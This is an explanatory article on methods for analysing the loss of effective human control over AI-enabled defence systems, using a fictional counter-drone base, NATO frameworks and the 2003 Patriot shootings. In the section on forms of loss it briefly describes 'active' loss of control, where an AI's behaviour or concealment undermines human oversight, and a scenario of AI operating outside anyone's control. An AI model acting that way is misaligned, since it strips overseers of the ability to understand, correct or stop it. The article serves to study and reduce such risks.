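# Risk analysis methods for loss of effective human control in AI-enabled defence systems

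## Background: AI in defence systems and the purpose of risk analysis

An AI-enabled defence system is a military system, physical or software only, in which artificial intelligence carries out part of the sensing, analysis, planning, recommendation or action. Armed forces that adopt such systems usually say people will stay in control of them. Risk analysis is a way to test that claim. Analysts describe the system and the people around it, then look for ways those people could lose the ability to understand, direct or stop it in time. They rank what they find and give the results to whoever designs, buys or authorises the system.

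### Weapons, command systems and decision support

Most public debate about AI in defence is about weapons. By late August 2026, Norway had activated at an air base a counter-drone system that can autonomously detect, identify and neutralise small drones, according to TechRadar's *Norway activates its first autonomous counter-drone system*.

A command system, such as Ukraine's Delta, combines reports about friendly and enemy forces into a shared picture and transmits orders. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has confirmed that targeting models inside Delta are being trained on real battlefield data, according to *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the think tank cep.

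A decision support system analyses information or makes recommendations but leaves the formal decision to a person. One example is software that analyses communications for intelligence staff. NATO's centre of excellence for command and control lists this software among the military uses of AI (C2COE, 2025).

These types of system overlap. A model that labels objects in drone video supports a decision when an analyst reads the labels the next morning. The same model becomes part of a weapon if it is connected to a launcher with a timer. The risk depends on how many people are involved and how many seconds pass between the model's output and its effect in the world, whatever the product is called.

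### Why states want people in control

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, lists the usual reasons for keeping people involved: performance, resilience, safety, legality and the ethical commitments of the states and organisations that build and use the system. The legal reason is that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places duties on people and states. A commander has to distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and can hardly do so through a system that nobody on the staff understands. The ethical reason is that a person should be accountable for a killing. An operator may improve performance by knowing of a rescue flight that is missing from the classifier's data, and may improve resilience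 by keeping a defence going after an enemy has learned to fool its cameras.

Earlier NATO work by Boardman and Butcher sorted these motives into *meaningful* human control, which concerns law and ethics, and *effective* human control, which concerns performance and military effect. Effective human control is human involvement that in practice lets people make informed choices in time to bring about wanted effects and prevent unwanted ones. A NATO team divided human control into six dimensions, including time and understanding of the situation.

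The motives can conflict. A longer pause before firing gives an operator a better chance of recognising a civilian aircraft, but also makes an attacking drone more likely to reach the fuel store. Analysts need to know which purpose a control serves before they can judge how bad its loss would be.

Including a person in a system's design does little to ensure effective human control. Delegates at UN talks on autonomous weapons use the term *nominal human control* for arrangements where a person is formally in charge but lacks the time, understanding or means to change what happens. That person may still take the blame afterwards, becoming what M. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

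No treaty specifies how much human control is enough. On 21 November 2026, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 states parties, failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules for lethal autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The states instead gave a group of governmental experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, with work starting in 2027, and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding. Russia's delegation held that humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Even a binding text might not cover decision-support systems,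 because the UN's guidance defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

For now, the standard for human control comes largely from national policy. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, requires "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" at every stage of an AI-enabled weapon's life, and accepts that the level of control will vary with the system and its use. Nobody can test a product against this requirement until someone has defined what would violate it.

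### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human control during use by the operator's place in the system's loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human *in the loop*, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Engineers also call this arrangement *supervisory control*. With a human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can intervene in real time.

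Supervisory control is the prominent model in the literature, according to a review by Tsamados and Taddeo that Boardman and McNeish cite. It seems to combine the machine's speed with a person's judgement, but it fails under conditions that are common in war. Enemy action or the environment may cut communications. Point defence, the close-in protection of a single site or ship, may need a faster response than a person can give. One operator may have too many systems to watch, or a single system may produce more information than a person can follow.

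Where that happens, *prior control* may be the only kind available. People exercise it before use by limiting the area, time, targets or permitted actions, and by setting criteria for aborting. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describes it as a kind of contract in which people use "advance control directives" to authorise actions for a future context, particularly for operations that run very slowly or too fast for real-time decisions.

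Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) discuss a Dutch approach in which commanders exercise meaningful human control while planning an attack, and they judge it too permissive. They argue that planning helps little with targets of opportunity, which by definition appear later, and that relying on it may leave an active weapon among civilians without human restraint. This objection is strongest where the surroundings change quickly and civilians are present, and weaker for a system that may fire only above a closed runway for the next hour. Boardman and McNeish come close to agreeing, since they hold that meaningful control does not exist unless prior control allows for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies.

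Most systems combine prior and real-time control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, 2023) treats control as spanning both forms. This view is more useful for an analyst because the limits a commander sets before an operation determine what is left for the operator to supervise during it, and a mistake in those limits can overload even an operator who does everything right.

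### The base-defence example

The following system is fictional, and its numbers describe no real product.

An air base has an AI-enabled defence against small drones. The software fuses radar and camera tracks, each of which is a running record of one moving object. It classifies each track and proposes intercepting those it classifies as hostile. A 12-second countdown then starts, and the system fires when it ends unless the single operator on duty vetoes the interception. Up to six tracks can be open at once. The data link between the operator's console and the launcher sometimes drops.

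The setting is fairly realistic. Vincent (2026) reported in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* that senior officials plan to field a counter-drone analytics product across the US military.

The operator in the example is on the loop, and the system fires unless the operator objects. Changing one setting, so that the system fires only after approval, would put the operator in the loop and turn the AI into decision support. With one track open, the operator has 12 seconds. If *n* tracks start their countdowns together and the operator divides the time evenly, each gets 12/*n* seconds, so six tracks get two seconds each. Dividing the time evenly is little help if a proper check takes a fixed time. At five seconds per check, the operator can finish only two of the six tracks before the countdowns end, and the system fires on the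 other four without a completed review.

The specification leaves one matter open on purpose: what the launcher does if the link drops during a countdown.

### The vocabulary of risk

Suppose an interceptor's launch countdown continues even if the launcher loses its link to the operator. If the link drops nine seconds into the countdown and the operator then presses the veto, the command never reaches the launcher and the interceptor launches.

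The *failure mode* is the way in which something fails to do what people need from it, here a veto that does not arrive. Its *cause* might be jamming or a corroded connector. The *hazard* is the state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions, here a running countdown that nobody can stop. If the track is a friendly helicopter, people die, but if it is an attacking drone, the shot is the right one and the crew may never notice that they had lost control. Analysts who study only accidents will miss the drone case, although the system was in the same state both times.

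*Severity* is how bad the loss would be, and *likelihood* is how probable the loss is over a stated period or number of engagements. A loss that is unlikely in any one engagement may be expected over a year. A *countermeasure* is anything that lowers the severity or the likelihood. For example, the designers might make the launcher cancel every countdown when the link drops. That would address the helicopter case, but it would also let an attacker with a jammer switch off the defence. *Residual risk* is what remains after the countermeasures, and a named authority must accept or refuse it.

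NATO documents define *risk* in different ways. One treats it as a negative potential that staff measure by probability and impact, while the alliance's operations doctrine follows ISO 31000, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The first definition is closer to how most risk registers work. The ISO definition is also useful because an uncontrolled system can defeat the purpose of a mission without injuring anybody.

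A *risk register* keeps these judgements in one place, with an entry for each risk. Organisations differ over the exact fields. A workable set, with an invented entry for the lost veto, looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | BD-07 |
| Failure mode | Veto does not reach the launcher before the countdown ends |
| Cause | Data link drops |
| Effect | System fires on a track that the operator meant to spare |
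| Severity | Very high: possible loss of a friendly or civilian aircraft |
| Likelihood | Unknown until trials count link failures during countdowns |
| Rating | High, provisionally |
| Countermeasure | Launcher cancels the countdown when the link drops |
| Owner | Lead engineer for the launcher's control software |
| Residual risk | Jamming can disable the defence; base commander to accept or refuse |

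### From description to decision

The risk register records each step of the analysis. Analysts first describe the system, and the description must cover the people, procedures and communications as well as the software. They use it to identify what could fail. They then rank the failures, since no project can treat them all, and propose countermeasures for the most important ones. Someone with the authority then decides whether to field the system, change it, restrict its use or drop it.

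Anything left out early in the analysis will also be missing from the later steps. If analysts describe the base-defence system as only a radar, a camera, a classifier and a launcher, they will miss the risk that one person faces six overlapping countdowns, however carefully they rank the other risks.

The analysis also has to be repeated. Boardman and McNeish want risk management during design to cover the possible loss of human involvement, with regular reviews of how the designers have divided tasks between person and machine, and with usability test results used in the assessment. They want further review after an armed force retrains a model or takes the system into a new environment, though they admit that doing this quickly in the middle of an operation will be hard. Adding a countermeasure also calls for a new analysis, because it changes the system. For example, once the launcher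 in the base-defence system cancels countdowns when the link is lost, the old description of that system is wrong.

### The missing standard tool

The NATO exploratory team that named the six dimensions, HFM-ET-178, listed "EHC [effective human control] risk analysis tools" among the things still needed. A larger NATO research group, HFM-330, built on that work over four years. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026), NATO released the group's report on 14 January 2026, and it presents 17 potential methods, from technical design practices to measures of situational awareness and organisational training. Nordic Defence Sector reported that the group stressed that no universal solution exists. Boardman and McNeish, drawing on the same research, concluded that specific methodologies still need significant further work.

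There is plenty of material outside NATO, but none of it quite fills the gap. The AutoPractices Project, in Denmark, published *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit of best practices for policymakers, developers and users. In March 2025, the engineering body SAE International issued a standard for STPA, a hazard analysis method that starts from how a system is controlled. The standard, cited in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), is for all industries and is not specific to human control of military AI, so users have to adapt it themselves. Some have begun to do so. In *Operationalizing Meaningful Human Control in MUM-T*, Vasiliadis and Dokas (2026) apply STPA to crewed aircraft that fly with uncrewed ones, looking for what they call the "false green", a mission that passes its risk check but should not have.

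Specialists also disagree about what kind of risk analysis tool is needed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper on AI systems in general, cites work holding that classic component-failure and probabilistic methods cannot handle loss of control in complex systems that include AI. Proposed replacements include STPA, new taxonomies and new forms of probabilistic assessment. The analysis of slow erosion of control is even less developed. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), exploratory research is needed even to produce a formal framework that clearly defines this erosion.

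As of late 2026, the open literature appears to contain no single standard tool for analysing the loss of effective human control in defence systems. Armed forces may have unpublished tools of their own. An analyst working from published sources has to borrow methods from safety engineering and human factors research, most of which predate modern AI, and adapt them to a system like the one at the fictional air base.

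## What effective human control consists of

Analysts need a definition of control before they can look for its loss. The definition best suited to risk analysis comes from two NATO research teams, which aimed partly to clear up the ambiguity of "meaningful human control".

### Meaningful, effective and nominal control

Boardman and Butcher separated the legal and ethical motives for human control from the military ones. They described control as "the ability to make timely, informed choices to influence AI-based systems", with the goal of achieving the best possible operational outcome. Boardman and McNeish report that the NATO group HFM-330 later reworded this in terms of wanted and unwanted effects. The definition of effective control given earlier follows the group's version.

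The new wording is easier to test because it leaves out the "best possible" outcome. A trial can show whether the operator could have stopped a shot at a helicopter, but nobody can show that an air base got the best possible result from a night of drone alarms.

The wording also covers both motives, since the unwanted effect may be an unlawful death or a burning fuel store. Boardman and Butcher had a reason for keeping the two together, which *Human-controllable AI* (2025) sets out. Law and ethics determine what human control has to achieve, but people can achieve it only if the design gives them the practical means. Effective control is therefore a condition of meaningful control. It also has military value of its own, on the premise that people and machines working together do better than either alone. (That premise can fail. A hurried operator may overrule a good classifier and make the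 result worse.)

Because the motives can conflict, pursuing one kind of control alone can damage the other. For example, a lawyer might insist that a person approve every shot. If the screen gives that person no information to judge by, the approval is only a formality, and it slows the base's defence.

Nominal human control looks the same from outside as effective control, because both have an operator, a display and a button. They differ in what the operator can know and do before the system fires.

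### The six dimensions

The earlier NATO team, HFM-ET-178, divided human control into six dimensions, each of which can rise or fall by degrees during a single engagement.

| Dimension | Weakest | Strongest | Sign at the air base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Freedom of choice:** how many of the possible courses of action the person can choose | One course, with no alternative | Every course that is physically possible | The operator can veto a shot or let it go ahead, but cannot ask for ten more seconds |
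| **Ability to affect the system:** the means to change its behaviour, live or in advance | No command has any effect | The person can redirect, limit or halt it at any point | The veto works only while the data link is up |
| **Time:** to take in information, decide and act | The effect comes before anyone can react | The person finishes every step with time to spare | Six tracks may share one 12-second window |
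| **Understanding of the situation:** how accurate the person's picture of events is | The person sees only the machine's label | The person has an accurate picture, including facts the machine lacks | The operator may or may not know that a rescue flight is due |
| **Understanding of the system:** its state, the quality of its information and the reasons for its output | A bare recommendation | The person knows what the recommendation rests on and how far to trust it | The screen shows "hostile" for a track that the camera never saw |
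| **Ability to predict:** how the system will behave in different conditions | Every action is a surprise | The person can say beforehand what it will do | Nobody knows what the launcher does if the link drops, because nobody has specified it |

Freedom of choice and the ability to affect the system are easy to confuse. When the link drops, the operator still has the same two options on the screen, but choosing either has no effect on the launcher. Repairing the link restores the ability to affect the system without adding any options. Adding options such as "hold" or "warn" would give the operator more freedom of choice, though each new option takes time to consider.

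Understanding the system means knowing its present state, and prediction means anticipating what it will do next. An operator may know that the camera has fogged over without knowing whether the classifier will keep its last label or start again from radar alone. Conversely, someone who has watched a hundred interceptions may predict the next one from habit without knowing why the system behaves as it does, and those predictions will fail when conditions change.

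A person often adds most to control by understanding the situation, provided that some of their information comes from outside the system. If the operator sees only the fused radar and camera display, a fault in the fusion software misleads both the operator and the machine. A telephone line to the control tower may improve the operator's understanding more than a better screen would.

### The time budget

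Time is the easiest dimension to quantify. If a countdown lasts *W* seconds and a proper check takes *c* seconds, an operator who faces several countdowns at once can finish *W*/*c* checks, rounded down. The earlier example assumed five seconds per check. If training reduces this to four, checking six tracks takes 24 seconds, but the countdown lasts 12, so the operator can check only three.

If an operator reviews only three of six tracks, the system fires on the other three unless the operator vetoes them without reviewing them, which may let a real attacker through. If one of the six is a friendly aircraft and the operator picks which tracks to review at random, there is a one in two chance that the friendly aircraft goes unreviewed.

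Even three reviews is optimistic, because three four-second checks use up the whole 12-second window. Each check has to cover the steps in HFM-330's draft requirement for time: understanding the situation and the system's state, predicting what the system will do, deciding, and carrying out the decision. If the operator takes one second to notice the alarm, the remaining 11 seconds allow only two complete reviews, so one fewer track is reviewed.

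Simultaneous countdowns are the worst case. If the six instead start *g* seconds apart and the operator takes them in order, the sixth countdown ends 5*g* + 12 seconds after the first one began, and the operator finishes the sixth check at 24 seconds. All six get a review if 24 ≤ 5*g* + 12, so the gap must be at least 2.4 seconds. That gap is too short for a longer raid, because the backlog keeps growing whenever tracks arrive less than four seconds apart. Eventually a countdown runs out, so an attacker who works this out will send drones in bunches.

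### Whether one dimension can make up for another

The simplest way to combine several dimensions is to add them up. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) does this for cyber weapons. It scores each system from 0 to 1 on how well the state deploying it understands it (weight 0.25), can predict it (0.25), can override it (0.30) and can audit its decisions afterwards (0.10), and on how much time the state has to intervene (0.10). The pass mark for the weighted total rises with the probability that a target is civilian, and is 0.875 when that probability is 85%.

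Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that a passing total can hide a low score on one property. A system with full marks on four properties and 0.60 on override totals 0.88 and passes, although their own standard for override is about 0.93. They therefore require a separate check of every property. The weights make the problem worse for time, since a system with zero for time and full marks elsewhere totals 0.90 and also passes. Zero for time means that an action becomes irreversible at the moment anyone can observe it, so a state could pass with a reliable abort button that nobody could press in time.

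People can exercise control over a point-defence gun before an engagement, even if the gun has to fire before any person could react. Hours earlier, officers may have fixed the sector, the speed and height of permitted targets, and the period for which the gun is live, and may have closed the airspace to civilian traffic. Rating control by its weakest dimension identifies the useless button, but it would also rate the crew as having no control over the gun, because they have no time to act during the engagement. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, argues that no system has autonomy without bounds, just as no person has rationality without bounds, and officers exercise their control over the gun by setting its bounds.

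The crew gives up the chance to correct a mistake. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, cites Crootof's point that a system becomes less predictable the longer it is active, because more unforeseen things can enter its surroundings. A gun running the same software may be under effective control if it is active for ten minutes but not if it is active for ten days. Kwik also found that specialists disagree on whether the law requires a live link to a person. Chengeta holds that people must take part in real time, van den Boogaard and Roorda deny that this is a strict legal requirement, and the campaign group Article 36 has left the question open.

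An operator may have ample time and a reliable stop button but still not know when to press it. Kwik gathers three explanations from the literature: the operator does not know the system, trusts it too much (automation bias, for which the next section gives the evidence), or lacks the context. For example, if an operator cannot tell friend from foe and vetoes one track in five, the veto will on average stop a fifth of the wrong shots and a fifth of the right ones, which is no better than vetoing at random. A more reliable button would not help this operator, and more time would help only if it brought more information.

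A commander who must approve every strike can still lack effective control if the software recommends more targets than people can check. Suppose a commander has an hour to approve a list of 200 targets, and checking the intelligence behind each one takes five minutes. The commander can check 12 and ten analysts can check another 120, which leaves 68 that nobody has examined. Ekelhof, whom Nayak and colleagues cite, regards control as spread across the whole targeting cycle, so the analysts' work counts towards the commander's control. However, it counts only if the commander learns which 68 targets were not checked.

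Van den Boogaard and Roorda, quoted by Kwik, claim that in such cases full power to decide on a system's use may "fully" compensate for a lack of capacity to understand its possible effects. This is true when a commander refuses, because rejecting the whole list prevents any harm from it and requires no knowledge of the software. The claim fails for approval, because a commander who approves the list without understanding the possible effects is not making an informed choice.

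When a drone loses its link, the effect on human control depends on which half of the link has failed. Kwik distinguishes the downlink, which carries information to the operator, from the uplink, which carries commands back. If the downlink fails, the operator can still send commands but lacks the information to choose the right ones. An operator who has lost only the uplink can see the drone making a mistake but cannot correct it. Nayak and colleagues give override a score of 0.5 when the abort command depends on an unreliable channel, although at any given moment the channel either works or doesn't.

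Once the whole link is lost, people can control the drone only through what they arranged beforehand. If it turns for home after 30 seconds without contact, and trials have shown that it does, they still control the effect that matters. If it keeps searching for targets, they are relying on a forecast that becomes more outdated as time passes.

These cases suggest that, for each unwanted effect, all six dimensions must be good enough for some person, or some group that shares its information, at some moment before the effect becomes irreversible. This rule is stricter than adding up the dimensions but less strict than judging control by the weakest one. The six need not all be present during the engagement or held by the operator. Good planning can make up for a weak veto, but a person who lacks the necessary information does not have effective control even with a good veto.

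Tight limits on a system's use can make up for some ignorance of how it works. Kwik reports Roorda's view that a commander who finds a weapon hard to understand will restrict its use more. This works if the restriction holds whatever the software does. A mechanical stop that keeps the launcher from pointing at the runway approach meets that condition, but a no-fire zone that the same poorly understood software enforces does not. Kwik and van Engers argue, however, that if a system is too opaque for its commander to understand, no use of it is lawful.

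*Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* (2025), the final report of the NATO Science and Technology Organization's HFM-330, lists "dimensions of control" that fit this rule well, although it uses "dimensions" in another sense. They are *when* control is exercised (in real time or before), *by whom* (one person or several) and *what* kind of control it is (direct or indirect). An analyst can use these to find the people and the moments, then apply the six dimensions to each.

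### Rival accounts

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions. It must *track* the relevant human reasons, meaning its behaviour changes when those reasons change. People must also be able to *trace* its outcomes to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it.

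The "system" includes the people who work in it, so a trial team at the air base could test tracking by replaying a raid with a rescue helicopter in place of one drone and seeing whether the outcome changes. With three tracks it probably would, because the operator has time to notice the helicopter, but with six it may not. The test reveals the same weakness as the time budget without measuring how long a check takes, though it does not show which dimension failed.

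Tracing, by contrast, is about who can be held responsible. A base commander who understood the system and signed for its risks might satisfy the condition even if nobody could have stopped a particular shot. Investigators would know whom to hold responsible, but that would not have saved the helicopter. Nayak and colleagues reasonably connect tracing with their audit score. Their link between tracking and their scores for understanding and prediction is less reasonable, because those scores measure what people know, while tracking is about whether the outcome responds to human reasons. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven, later tried to turn the theory into properties that developers can act on.

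The 2023 edition of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander who decides to switch the base defence on for the night has exercised some judgement over the use of force, whether or not anyone later uses the veto. This standard suits the point-defence gun, but "appropriate", like the UK's "context-appropriate", sets no minimum.

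The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved in the same direction, to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction*, goes further and proposes replacing control with command, arguing that the word "control" assumes simple machines and officers who micromanage them. Under *mission command*, which NATO has adopted as its general philosophy, a leader states the purpose and the acceptable risk and leaves subordinates to work out the method.

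Under mission command, subordinates can decide how to carry out the commander's intent because they share the commander's understanding and have earned the commander's trust. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, and for several of them they answer "Yes and No". A commander who delegates more to a machine also needs to predict more of what it will do, so using the term "mission command" instead of "control" leaves the analyst with much the same work.

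Engineers have long used a ten-step scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At step 1 the person does everything, and at step 10 the computer acts and ignores the person. At step 5 the computer acts if the person approves. At step 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, as at the air base.

The scale is too simple for risk analysis because it records very little beyond who acts by default. The air base system stays at step 6 whether one track is open or six, whether the operator is trained or new, and whether the countdown lasts 12 seconds or 12 minutes. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens improved on the scale in 2000 by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At the air base, the first two are almost wholly automatic, so the operator judges the machine's proposal largely from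 information the machine has gathered and analysed. The four ratings still leave out the operator's time and understanding. Boardman and McNeish similarly find the phrase "on the loop" clear but liable to oversimplify.

### The objection that the concept is too vague

There are so many accounts of human control that some specialists doubt the concept is usable. Among the terms people use for it, Boardman and McNeish list five adjectives, from "sufficient" to "meaningful", and nine nouns, from "participation" to "agency", which together make 45 possible phrases.

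Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Article 36, which brought "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, left the term's content open as what Moyes of that organisation called "a space for discussion and negotiation". Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, warned that without an agreed meaning the term could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase or lead to bad policy. Kwik adds that until someone specifies what human control consists of, the claim that it ensures compliance with the law cannot be false, or true in any useful way. Risk analysts have the same problem, since two teams with different ideas of control will fill in different risk registers for the same system.

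Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that helps states talk to each other and avoid the dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins. They also say that its content still needs to be filled in. The ambiguity does not help an engineer who has to set the length of a countdown.

Kwik argues that accounts of human control look inconsistent mainly because each is a loose list of demands. From statements and papers published between 2013 and 2021, Kwik extracts five elements and arranges them in the order a commander encounters them. The first is *awareness* of the weapon and its surroundings, which informs both *weaponeering*, the decision whether to use this weapon at all, and *context control*, the limits on its use. Awareness and context control together make *prediction* possible. *Accountability* follows from the other four, because a commander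 who understood the weapon and its surroundings, foresaw the effects and chose to use it has no excuse for the result.

The order is useful because it shows that an early failure undermines the later steps. A base commander who doesn't know that the classifier has never seen a helicopter will set the wrong limits and then make the wrong forecast. The agreement Kwik finds is less impressive, because the method looks for common ground and gives every source equal weight. The sources contradict each other on the live link, and Kwik includes it with a caveat and leaves the dispute open. The framework also begins with the officer who deploys the weapon. It covers the engineer who chose 12 seconds for the countdown only indirectly, when that officer considers whether the design is good enough to use.

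Kwik does not say how much awareness is enough, and the NATO dimensions do not set a threshold either. HFM-330's draft requirements put terms such as "sufficient time" in square brackets for each project to fill in. Choosing a number does not solve the problem by itself, because a small difference in scoring can change the result. Nayak and colleagues include a hypothetical, well-governed system that scores 0.91, above the pass mark of 0.875. If an assessor scores it 0.05 lower on every property, its total falls to 0.86 and it fails. They describe their weights as illustrative and found no published study in which experts had set weights for these properties.

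The better reply to the objection is to define "enough" for one system in one setting. "The operator has sufficient time" is too vague to verify, but anyone can verify that "the operator can complete a four-second check of every open track before its countdown ends" is false for the base-defence system with six simultaneous tracks. An analyst needs one such statement for each unwanted effect and does not need a definition that covers all weapons. These statements are straightforward to write for time and for the ability to affect the system, but much harder for understanding, because two competent teams could choose different tests of what an operator knows and reach different conclusions about the same console.

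## How human control is lost

People have lost effective control of a system when they can no longer understand, direct or stop it in time to prevent an unwanted effect. This definition depends on what the responsible people could have done, so they can lose control of a system that is working perfectly. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) instead defines a loss of effective control as any situation where an autonomous system stops behaving as its operator intends. That leaves out an unstoppable countdown against a real attacking drone, where the system is still behaving as intended, so an analyst needs the stricter first definition.

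Scharre's account is more helpful on how bad a loss could become. *Damage potential* is the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it or it stops by itself. It depends on the task, the surroundings and the time between failure and correction, including the time an operator needs to notice the failure. Suppose a fault makes the air base's classifier label every aircraft hostile, and the launcher holds eight interceptors. The first track appears immediately and another follows every 12 seconds. An operator who takes 65 seconds to recognise the fault and switch off the launcher will be too late to stop five shots. If the link is down, the launcher could fire all eight interceptors. Scharre adds that other weapons of the same type may share the fault and fail at the same time.

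### Forms of loss

Human control can be lost suddenly, as when a communications link drops during a countdown. It can also be lost over months, as when an operator who used to check every track starts checking only the odd-looking ones and eventually checks none. The dropped link will appear in a log, but the only sign of the gradual loss may be a fall in the number of vetoes, which an improving classifier would also cause.

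People sometimes recover control too late for it to matter. If the link drops nine seconds into the 12-second countdown and returns two seconds later, the operator has one second left to veto. If it returns after four seconds, the console works again, but the interceptor has already launched. For each failure, an analyst therefore needs to know when control returns and when the effect becomes irreversible.

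The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In a passive loss, people stop exercising oversight, perhaps because they trust the system too much or cannot understand it. In an active loss, the AI's behaviour undermines their control. Longer countdowns and better training might help an inattentive operator but would do little about software that conceals what it is doing.

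Some losses of control arise only when systems interact. Suppose two neighbouring bases use the same counter-drone system. Each system may work well alone, but an interceptor from one base appears on the other's radar as a small, fast aircraft. If the second system fires at it, the first must deal with another track that looks hostile, even though neither operator has made a mistake.

The *International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" only for a much more extreme scenario, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A three-second link failure at the air base does not meet that definition, even if it kills a helicopter crew. Experts disagree widely about how likely the extreme scenario is, but their estimates don't help predict how often a veto will fail to reach a launcher. Losses of control like the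 one at the air base have already happened, with much simpler software than today's.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, but its crews were in much the same position as the operator at the fictional air base.

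On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and so as a threat to the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

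The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that several failures had combined. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made them much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a relay through another unit and a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and given little attention to false alarms. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

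A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt.

Scharre reconstructs the second fatal shooting, on 2 April, in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire at once. A ballistic missile then appeared on one battery's screen, but it was a false track, probably caused by interference between Patriot radars operating close together. The headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battery was in automatic mode, and it fired two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready. They hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

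In March the crew chose to fire, based on information they had almost no means of checking. In April, the standby procedure, introduced as a countermeasure to the first accident, turned an order that people understood as preparation into an order to shoot, so on Scharre's account nobody chose to fire.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the identification equipment, the lack of a shared air picture, and a largely automatic operating style in which crews were trained to trust the software. That style suited a mass missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles amid 41,000 coalition sorties. With up to 60 batteries operating, the task force estimated that there were millions of possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. If the chance of a wrong shot were one in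 a million per encounter, two million encounters would be expected to produce two wrong shots.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings for years, blamed uncritical trust in the automation and training too shallow for crews to supervise it. The fault therefore lay partly with the people who had designed the crews' job, long before the crews had only a minute to decide.

### Workload, misplaced trust and faded skill

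Time pressure limits how many tracks an operator can check, and competing tasks make each check worse. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated the effect of competing tasks in 1993. Their volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults the automation missed. They caught about 33% of these faults when the automation's reliability was constant and 82% when it varied, which gave them less reason to relax. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of the missed faults.

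Suppose the air base's classifier is wrong about one track in 50 and a busy operator catches a third of its errors. One track in 75 still gets the wrong treatment. A risk register that lists "operator veto" as a countermeasure that removes the error would badly understate the risk.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead operators to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to follow the machine when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both errors in a flight simulation in 1999. Students with an automated aid responded to 59% of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without one responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, participants followed it about two times in three, although other instruments contradicted it.

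*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), the largest study in a military setting, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short familiarisation course could therefore make a new operator more prone to automation bias. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the experiment predates the current generation of language models.

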